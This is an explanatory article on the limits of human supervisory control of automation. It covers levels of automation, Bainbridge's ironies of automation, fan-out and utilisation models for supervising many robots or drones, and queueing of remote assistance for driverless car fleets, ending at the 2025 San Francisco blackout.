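# Limits of supervisory control: how human capacity and gaps in automation cause errors

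## What a human supervisor of automation does and how the arrangement fails

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors automation that controls a process, and occasionally intervenes. Examples of supervisors include pilots using autopilot, staff in a power-station control room, people who remotely monitor a fleet of driverless taxis, and programmers who give a software agent a task and review the result. Research on supervisory control goes back to the 1960s and belongs mostly to human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together.

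Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the subject much of its vocabulary. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people: a manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results for the manager. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) puts a computer in place of the staff and defines the term both strictly and broadly. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop. It measures something in the process, compares the measurement with a target, acts to reduce the difference and measures again, with only general authorisation from the person. The broad sense also includes computers that condense data for a display, or expand a short command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The two can look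 identical to the supervisor because everything passes through the computer either way, so the supervisor may not know whether anything is correcting the machine's work as it happens.

### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing (which he has also called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, an operator restarting a nuclear reactor after maintenance plans when she decides how fast to raise power, which tasks to leave to the automatic controllers and when she would shut down. She instructs when she enters that plan into the computer, partly as set points, the target values that the controllers hold. She monitors while the controllers work, and adjusts a set point if a temperature drifts. If a pump fails, she may intervene by interrupting the automatic control to stop one operation and start another by hand.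 She uses what she learns to plan the next start-up.

These functions recur at different rates. The operator constantly monitors and makes small adjustments in a short loop, returns to instructing the computer after an intervention, and applies what they have learned to planning only at long intervals.

The division of work between person and machine also depends on the kind of problem. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a nuclear plant in which electronics trigger the main safeguards against extreme abnormalities, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The operator takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening failures entirely. Automation thus handles the extreme cases that engineers can define in advance and leaves the ambiguous ones to the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy attributed this division mostly to engineers' inability to write down the system's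 equations or the criteria for controlling it well in non-routine situations, and little to human talent. Computers have taken over a good deal of the work since 1984, but the division remains.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) later published a list of the functions that includes a sixth, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing deserves its own place because an operator can notice that a reading is wrong and know how to work every valve in the plant without knowing what has happened.

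### Levels and stages of automation

The machine can do more or less of this work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and most later writers use some version of it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it does not involve the person at all.

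Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the operator's job because silence then counts as consent rather than refusal. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes both arrangements in the Patriot air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically leave the system in automatic mode.

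A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each its own level in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The control room from the earlier example might score high on gathering, because sensors collect every reading, and medium on analysis, because an alarm system groups the readings. It might score low on deciding, because the operator chooses what to do, and high on acting, because motors then turn the valves.

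Choosing a level of automation for even one stage is difficult. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave detailed data with a little filtering, while the other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. Military personnel found that the detailed display was too much work and that the graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem. The results were preliminary, but any designer who condenses information to save a supervisor's effort faces the same tradeoff between workload and understanding.

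### Skills, rules and knowledge

Looking at the operator's mental work helps show which parts of the job are hard to automate and hard to do in a hurry. The standard account of that work comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. His 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of behaviour.

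Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention, as in handwriting or riding a bicycle. People usually cannot explain how they do it. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, which the person may have found by experience, learnt from a colleague or read in a manual. People can usually state the rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no such rule exists. The person has to state the goal explicitly, form a plan, and test it by trial and error or by reasoning from a mental model of the system. The name is slightly misleading, since a rule is knowledge too, but Rasmussen uses "knowledge" here to mean an understanding of how the system works.

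His example is a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator holding the flow at a set point uses skill, treating the needle as a continuous signal and constantly correcting the deviation. She may also know the rule that if the valve is closed and the meter still reads above its proper resting point, the meter needs recalibrating. In that case the reading is a sign that triggers the rule. If she recalibrates the meter and it still shows flow through a closed valve, the rule no longer helps. She has to think about what the pipes and the valve are physically doing, and may suspect a leak.

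In supervisory control, "higher-level problem solving" means this last kind of work, diagnosing and planning where no stored rule fits. "Higher" refers to the level of abstraction rather than difficulty. Landing in a gusting crosswind, for example, can be very difficult but is still largely a matter of skill.

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 showed how difficult it is to move up to that level. A feedwater pump failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, letting coolant escape, but nothing in the control room indicated that the valve was stuck. No instrument measured the level of coolant in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the system's pressure, and it looked acceptable. The core partly melted. One operator later told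 Congress that he had interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another said that the crew had still been trying to work out which procedure to follow, and that the one that would have covered their situation "has not been written, in fact." Rasmussen cites the testimony to show how hard people find it to stop looking for a rule that does not exist.

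He also explains why this kind of reasoning is fragile. People can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they have to work through a web of causes as a chain of simple steps, and they are little inclined to pause, go back and develop an alternative. He adds that experiments and numerical models work best for skill-based and rule-based behaviour. The behaviour that matters most in an unforeseen emergency is therefore the hardest to test beforehand, which makes it difficult to judge whether an arrangement is safe.

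### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) what happens to an operator's abilities when a machine takes over the routine work. She drew her cases from process plants and flight decks.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little thought about how to support them. The designer's own errors also stay in the system. Bainbridge held that these can be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that the people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish.

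The human operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. Manual skills fade without use, and operators develop knowledge of the plant only by applying it and seeing the results, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants then in operation relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

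Taking over also requires up-to-date information. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, so they took control with predictions and decisions they could draw on later. A supervisor who must step in suddenly has had no time to prepare and acts on minimal information. Supervisors have to intervene because something unusual is happening, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are unlikely to be either.

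The computer was installed to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more factors into account, so the operator monitoring it cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them, and Bainbridge called the task impossible. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees the trend only when it is too late to control.

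In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

This argument relies on other people's studies, includes few numbers, and is only a claim about what can happen. Some of the studies she cites point the other way. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better results for a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Automation therefore does not always leave the supervisor worse prepared. Much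 depends on whether it removes thinking the person will need later or manual work that was interfering with that thinking.

### Two sources of failure and how they are coupled

Supervisory control can fail because the person has too much or too little to do, and it can fail because the automation is deficient.

Supervision can fail when the operator has too much to do or too little. At Three Mile Island, hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a very short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring some of the information that did not fit. The same limit on attention restricts fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Operators with too little to do can become bored. Bainbridge counted monitoring among the worst types of job, both very boring and very responsible,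 and knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Cummings and colleagues draw the relation between workload and performance as an arch, with performance highest at moderate workload, adapting a law that Yerkes and Dodson stated in 1908. The curve is only a sketch and doesn't show where overload begins in any particular control room, because that depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of events, training and experience. The only way to know a supervisor's workload is to measure it, since the level of automation doesn't reliably indicate it either. Cummings and colleagues list boredom and complacency among the effects of too little automation, whereas Bainbridge found boredom in jobs where automation had taken over nearly all the work.

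Automation is deficient when it encounters a problem it cannot solve. The cause is often brittleness, which means that a system performs well in the conditions it was built or trained for but fails sharply outside them. The machine may then produce a wrong answer, prompt the supervisor for input, or hand over the whole task.

Each of these outcomes makes work for a person, so gaps in the automation add to the demands on human capacity. Someone has to answer the question, pick up the abandoned task, or notice the wrong answer, which means checking the right answers too. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

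Better automation reduces this demand, but by less than it reduces the number of problems. Suppose a machine passes six problems an hour to its supervisor, three easy ones that take two minutes each and three hard ones that take eight. Together they fill half of the supervisor's hour. If engineers then automate the easy ones, the number of interruptions falls by half but the work falls by only a fifth, and all the remaining problems are hard.

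The Patriot missile system shows how closely gaps in automation and human limits are coupled. When batteries operated near one another, false targets appeared on the operators' screens. A crew in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to decide whether a target was false and, if it was real, whether it was friendly. Cummings and colleagues judge that too short. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Better radar processing might have made these decisions unnecessary, and more time might have helped the crews make them correctly.

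Designers cannot eliminate the coupling, because they cannot foresee every disturbance. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) concluded that an operator who deals with an unforeseen event is completing the design of the system on the spot. To do that well, the operator needs to know why the designers built the system as they did, for instance before overriding a protective interlock. Manuals usually explain how equipment works but seldom give these reasons. They report that when plants asked their suppliers such questions, this often set off a search through the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew had moved to another post.

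### Human error without blame

When such an arrangement fails, the report is likely to mention "human error". *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* states that no definition is universally agreed, but that most people accept that an error involves some kind of deviation. A slip or lapse is a deviation from the person's own intention, as when a hand goes to the wrong switch. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was the wrong way to reach the goal. The psychologist James Reason's 1990 definition, reproduced in *Human error* (Vatn, 2021), covers both. Under this definition, an error occurs when planned actions fail to achieve what the person wanted and no unforeseeable event is responsible.

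Reason's definition of error compares a result with an aim, but leaves open who should have prevented the difference. There are good reasons to separate the question of whether an error occurred from the question of who was responsible for preventing it. According to *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), people in a complex system act locally, without knowledge of the whole, and outcomes emerge from the interactions of people and technology. The definition also applies to everyone whose plans shaped the event, including designers. The operators at Three Mile Island made a mistake in Reason's sense because they carried out their intended actions and those actions made the accident worse. Whoever planned a control room in which a relief valve could stick open without any indication also made a mistake in this sense.

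## Estimating how many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare a machine's neglect time (how long it can work alone) with its interaction time (how long a person must spend on it each time it needs attention). Olsen and Goodrich (2003) combined the two in an equation in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and the models in common use still rely on neglect time. Later researchers have mostly found that the equation overestimates fan-out.

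### Deriving the fan-out equation

Suppose a machine works well for 9 minutes after each instruction and then needs 1 minute of attention. One full cycle takes 10 minutes, and the supervisor is busy for one of them, so the machine takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction the robot attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

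Fan-out is the reciprocal of attention demand:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The fan-out in the example is 10, because the supervisor can spend a minute on each of ten machines in turn and return to the first just as its 9 minutes unattended run out.

The "+ 1" counts the machine the supervisor is attending to, which makes sense only if that machine keeps working during the interaction. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) handles this by dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a machine makes effective progress after an instruction, whether or not anyone is attending to it. It includes the interaction for a car, which moves while its driver steers, but not for a factory robot, which stands still while someone sets it up. If the ten machines in the example had to stop for attention, only nine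 would be working at any moment and the fan-out would be 9.

Both figures are ideal upper limits. They assume that the supervisor has no spare time and that the machines need help one after another at perfect intervals. They also assume that the machines are similar and independent, so that helping one does not change what another needs.

A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that lengthens neglect time can also lengthen interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so much effort that its attention demand would go up. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this doesn't help a team that needs to find something quickly.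 Designers therefore need to fix the standard of performance before comparing fan-outs.

### Measuring each quantity

Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time with a curve that plots a machine's effectiveness against the time since anyone last attended to it. Neglect time is how long effectiveness takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. It depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, since a robot in a cluttered room gets stuck sooner.

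One way to measure neglect time is to put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes progress. When Olsen and Wood tried this in simulation, the times were consistently longer than in actual use. Videotapes showed some of the reasons. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end before they got stuck. They also gave the robots shorter goals because they did not trust them to work out small problems. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which runs from each command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command.

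There are two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to add machines until the team's performance stops improving, which is realistic but takes many trials at each fleet size. The other is to give a person more machines than they can use and count how many are working on average, although the surplus machines may distract the person. Both methods give too low a figure if the task cannot occupy all the machines. Olsen and Wood first started all their robots in one corner of a map, where the robots crowded the edge of the explored area. They had to spread the robots around the outside of the map to get a useful measurement.

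Interaction time is harder to measure because much of it is thought. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, deciding what it should do next and entering the command. A computer can directly time only the entry of the command, which they considered a minor part of the work with several robots. They therefore estimated interaction time by dividing activity time by measured fan-out. They called the result "interaction effort" because they did not claim it was an exact time.

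This let them test the equation. If it is right, interaction effort should depend on the interface and stay the same when the robots become more capable. In each of several competitions, eight people raced to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available and cash prizes for the fastest. The simple robots drove straight ahead until they met an obstacle. The bouncing robots deflected off obstacles, and the planning robots worked out a path around any obstacle within range of their sensors.

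| Robot | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles | Mean fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Interaction effort stayed between about 2.7 and 3.4 in all six cases, and Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference between robot types. Fan-out varied sixfold with the same interface, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the machine and the task.

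The result gives the equation less support than it first appears to. Dividing the average length of a working period by the average number of robots at work gives the average time between commands, so the result shows only that people issued commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had.

That rate changed in some tests. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They attribute the drop in effort to people spending less time monitoring robots and switching between them when fewer are running. If so, interaction time grows with the size of the fleet, and a designer who measures it on a single machine will overestimate fan-out. A smaller display that forced people to scroll also reduced the planning robots' fan-out, from 5.11 to 3.97. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89,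 meaning that people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

The basic equation has no term for a machine that needs help and does not get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added one. They distinguish three kinds of wait:

- **Interaction wait:** the supervisor is attending to the machine but has not yet understood the problem, solved it and sent a command.
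- **Queue wait:** the supervisor is busy with another machine.
- **Wait from lost situation awareness:** the supervisor has not realised that the machine needs help. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so the wait time in the revised equation is the sum of the other two:

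fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

In the earlier example, adding a minute of waiting to each cycle nearly halves the estimate, to 9 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5 machines.

The revised equation counts a minute of waiting as a minute of interaction. This is reasonable when the supervisor has not noticed the problem and is doing nothing else useful. But when a machine waits in a queue because the supervisor is helping another, the equation counts the same minute twice, once as waiting for the first machine and once as interaction with the second. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as an accurate prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

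They tested the idea in a simulation with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets. None had operated drones professionally. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed preplanned routes. The person monitored them, replanned when something unexpected happened, and usually gave the commands to arm and fire. Everyone did one 30-minute session with 7 events that required replanning and another with 13.

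Three people used each of four versions of the display. The first showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommendations for changing the schedule. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The person still had to replan routes and check that each action was appropriate, which is more work than the usual term for this arrangement, "management by exception", might suggest.

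Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of wait time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction waits and 35 seconds for queues. Typically, a person forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the wait times from the busier sessions into their equation, and predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% with the most automated version, which should have removed most of the queues and shortened the interactions. But automating the arming and firing did not ensure that people noticed when a plan had gone wrong.

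The third display also shows that a tool meant to reduce workload can increase it. People who used it became absorbed in resolving the busy periods the computer predicted, and a recommended change sometimes fixed one conflict but created another. While people worked on the schedule, they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the busier sessions. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these people were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

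With only three people per display, the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few participants. Everyone in the experiment also had four drones. Queues generally get longer as a fleet grows, so the measured waits may be too short for a fleet of six. It is safer to measure waits again at the fleet size the designer intends to use.

Interaction time also includes the time a supervisor needs to rebuild a mental picture of a machine's situation after turning to it from another machine. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements and clicks which drone a person had selected, but not when the person had finished reorienting. Designers would not shorten this reorientation time by making commands faster to enter.

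### What the supervisor believes a machine can do

Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who do not trust a robot intervene sooner, so neglect time depends partly on the supervisor as well as the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate these influences by replacing neglect time with both how long a robot can work by itself and how long the supervisor estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the estimate and the ability grows.

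In the earlier example, misjudging how long a machine can work alone reduces the number of machines working, whether the estimate is too low or too high. If the supervisor believes a machine can work alone for 4 minutes when it can manage 9, they return too early and can look after only five machines. If they believe it can manage 14 minutes, each machine sits idle for 5 minutes before they return. In a fleet of ten, only six or seven machines would then be working at any moment, even though the supervisor would have time to spare.

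*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, modelled on an escape room, that records ability and belief separately. A player sends robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player also estimates how long each robot will work independently. The robots travel in straight lines at set speeds, so the software can calculate the actual time. It also records every second how many robots are active. Players cannot watch the robots continuously, which keeps observation separate from interaction. A second version adds walls and traffic, and lets players give a robot several tasks at once.

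In the *Fan-Out Revisited* study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The size of the error depends on how well the supervisor judges the robots, so a designer cannot correct an old estimate by subtracting a fixed percentage. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) describes a follow-up in a new test environment, where the new model was again more accurate than the two older ones.

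In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that fan-out depends on how well the person's attention matches the robot's capability, not on the robot's autonomy alone. Making a machine more capable will therefore do little to increase fan-out if its supervisor keeps checking it as often as before. Training, or a display that shows how long the machine can safely continue, might help more. Perkins's model is easiest to apply when someone can calculate how long a machine can run unattended, which is straightforward for a robot in a game and much harder for a vehicle in traffic.

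### Measured limits and why they differ

Experiments have produced very different limits. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies of people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. Dixon and colleagues found that one person could navigate a small drone and operate its payload if automation or audible alerts reduced the workload. They thought reliable automation might let one person control two drones. Cummings and Guerlain found in a missile-retargeting experiment that one person could control up to 12 Tactical Tomahawk missiles.

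The level of control explains much of this difference. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe three nested tasks: keeping a vehicle in stable flight, navigating it and managing its mission. The inner tasks have to come first, because a drone that is out of control cannot follow a route or complete a mission. A person who flies a drone by hand therefore has little attention left for anything else. The missiles in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment flew and navigated by themselves, so people only had to manage the mission.

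The pace of the mission also matters. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report an estimate, which takes workload and operational demands into account, that one person could control five armed drones on a mission against air defences. People did well with any of the decision aids at low workload, but did worse when workload was high. Lewis and colleagues suggested that one person could control eight flying munitions searching a wide area, but they assumed that the munitions would detect targets and divide up the work among themselves, which no operational system could yet do. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubted that these numbers could be meaningfully compared, because the studies used different definitions of control and different levels of automation.

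The differences also depend on whether the machines are independent. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* limits fan-out to similar robots that do not depend on one another, where the supervisor's work grows in proportion to their number. If the supervisor must coordinate the robots closely, the work grows faster than that. Four robots form 6 pairs in which one robot might get in the other's way, and eight form 28. An estimate of interaction time from one robot working alone does not include this coordination work.

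In Adams, Hamell and Walker's 2024 study, one person supervised 100 robots, far more than in the earlier experiments. The task was complex. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson classify it as hierarchical, interdependent and time-constrained, with the supervisor responsible for working out the strategy. Under the basic equation, one person could supervise 100 separate robots only if each needed no more than 36 seconds of attention an hour.

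Instructing robots as a group avoids much of the work of instructing each one, since one command can direct many robots. Perkins found that group commands are necessary for large teams but make it harder to observe and direct individual robots. The number of machines a person can send on a mission may therefore be much larger than the number they can help when something goes wrong. A safety case that relies on a person helping individual machines should use the smaller number.

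In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) worked with the drone delivery company Wing to study six of its pilots in a simulator. Each pilot completed two one-hour trials, the first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight and the second with a target of 80 to 100. The pilots monitored the drones, the weather and other air traffic. In each trial, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two did so at once, and bad weather arrived towards the end. The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors, including an eye tracker and a chest-worn monitor, and asked the pilots questions to test their situation awareness.

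Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between the conditions. Workload generally stayed in the normal range, and situation awareness was good or very good throughout. They concluded that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot's performance worse.

This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. With six pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Every pilot did the busier trial second, so practice may also have offset some of the extra load. More importantly, the numbers of crewed aircraft and weather changes did not rise with the number of drones. Wing's drones handle many unexpected events without help, and a pilot who decides that the weather is too bad can pause the whole operation. Each extra drone therefore added very little interaction time, and the fan-out equation also gives a high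 limit in that case.

The Wing results show that the number of machines can be a poor measure of a supervisor's work. The number of events that require a person and the time each one takes would be more useful measures. The Wing trials tested traffic and weather, but not a series of drones with separate faults that each needed attention. They also provide little evidence about whether a pilot would notice a rare fault after hours with nothing to do. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase with factors they expected to affect performance, such as a larger area and more varied geography.

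### Utilisation as a warning level

Because the events matter more than the number of machines, designers often look at utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that required tasks take up. For a fleet of similar machines, utilisation is the number of machines multiplied by the attention demand of each. Ten machines that each take a tenth of the supervisor's time give a utilisation of 100%. The basic fan-out equation gives the fleet size at which utilisation reaches 100%, which is ten in this example. A designer who wants to stay at 70% would assign seven machines.

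Cummings and Mitchell state that several studies found significantly worse performance when operators worked beyond 70% utilisation. They cite three works, including the missile experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. This evidence makes 70% a useful warning but doesn't establish it as a limit for every kind of supervision. The number of machines that brings a supervisor to 70% also varies widely between tasks.

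Queueing theory gives another reason to keep utilisation well below 100%. In the simplest standard model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is the average handling time multiplied by utilisation / (1 − utilisation). If requests take a minute on average, the wait is 1 minute at 50% utilisation, 2 minutes 20 seconds at 70% and 9 minutes at 90%. The model exaggerates the waits for a small fleet, because a machine that is already waiting does not make new requests. Waits grow faster and faster as utilisation rises, with no threshold at 70%, and the acceptable utilisation depends on how long a machine can safely wait.

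Low utilisation can also be misleading. Cummings and Mitchell recorded times when a drone waited for help while the supervisor was not engaged in any task, because the supervisor had lost situation awareness. Those minutes would be counted as spare capacity in a utilisation figure, although they were the largest source of delay in the experiment. Designers should therefore measure how long machines wait for help as well as how busy the supervisor is.

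*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from a single robot on four tasks to estimate the load on one operator supervising ten robots in training. In the most demanding task, the robot needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds, which gives an estimated operator utilisation of 30.8% for ten robots. In the least demanding task, it needed 21 seconds in 2,472, which gives 8.5%. If a designer simply scaled these figures up to 70% utilisation, one person could supervise 22 robots on the first task and 82 on the second.

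The paper cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long each can wait. If ten robots needed help at random and independently, two or more would need it at once for about two minutes in every hour, even at 30.8% utilisation.

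## Staffing for moments when many machines need help at once

The estimate for the ten robots assumes that each one needs help independently of the others, but machines in a fleet often have the same problem at the same time. A power cut or a software fault can leave hundreds of them needing help within minutes, and a staff that copes easily on ordinary days can then fall far behind.

A fleet of driverless vehicles often relies on one pool of people for remote assistance, which is information or advice given to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Aurora (2026) and six other developers described this work in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, said in its letter that its agents do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system matches it with a free agent trained for that kind of request. The exchange typically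 lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool.

### How a shared queue behaves

How long a car waits depends on the arrival rate (how many requests come in per minute), the handling time (how long an agent spends on each) and the number of agents. Together these give the pool's utilisation:

utilisation = arrival rate × handling time / number of agents

Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends one request every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and utilisation is 71%. The numbers of agents and cars match figures Waymo has published, but the request rate and handling time are assumptions.

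Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal because a request waits only when all 70 agents are busy. The table compares the pool with a single agent who has their own group of cars, using the queueing model from the earlier estimates for one supervisor, extended to a pool.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one agent | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1 minute 15 seconds | almost none |
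| 90% | 4 minutes 30 seconds | about 1 second |
| 97% | 16 minutes | about 10 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | about 40 seconds |

Waits rise steeply near full load because little capacity is left to clear a backlog. At 90% utilisation, the pool can clear 14 more requests a minute than arrive, so a chance backlog of 28 takes two minutes to clear. At 99%, it can clear only 1.4 more than arrive, so the same backlog takes 20 minutes.

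A large pool can also be close to its limit while waits are still short. At 90% utilisation the average wait is about a second, but an 11% rise in requests would use up all the remaining capacity. A manager who watches only waiting times will therefore notice the problem later than one who watches the arrival rate.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) calculates the probability that a pool will have too few supervisors. It studies automated cars merging onto a highway, where a remote supervisor takes control if a collision is possible within the next few seconds. Cars that communicate and make room for one another reduce the need for supervision by orders of magnitude. Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for supervision is more effective than adding supervisors. Their result is mathematical and covers only merging,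 but designers of other fleets can make the same comparison.

### Why an average ratio misleads

The example has 43 cars per agent. That ratio doesn't show whether the agents can keep up, even though it looks like a fan-out.

Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights near 800 of the cars, and each of those cars then sends a help request every 5 minutes. Together they send 160 requests a minute and the other 2,200 cars send 73, for a total of about 233. The agents can still clear only 140 a minute, although the ratio of cars to agents has not changed.

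If 3,000 cars ask for help independently and send 100 requests a minute on average, the number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of minutes. A staffing plan that assumes independence would rule out 233 requests in a minute. That many would practically never occur by chance, but a single power cut can cause them.

The backlog grows by about 93 requests a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If cars drive for 5 or 30 minutes between requests and agents answer in order of arrival, the queue levels off when the average wait reaches nearly 5 minutes. By then about 670 cars are waiting, and most of that backlog builds up in the first 15 minutes.

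The queue has stopped growing only because so many cars have stopped. Nearly half of the cars in the blackout area are waiting for an answer. Every car shares the same queue, so about 300 of the waiting cars are in places where the traffic lights still work. If agents answered those cars first, the number waiting would fall to about 430. But all of the remaining cars would be in the blackout area, where the average wait would rise to more than 6 minutes and a stopped car is more likely to block a junction.

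The real capacity may be lower than 140 requests a minute because some agents may lack the training for the kind of request that is surging, and handling times may change under pressure, especially if each agent takes on several cars at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance got worse. Pilot tests had already shown that handling four at once was highly demanding. Participants resolved the fewest requests with the interface that required them to draw a car's path by dragging the cursor.

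### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked during smaller outages.

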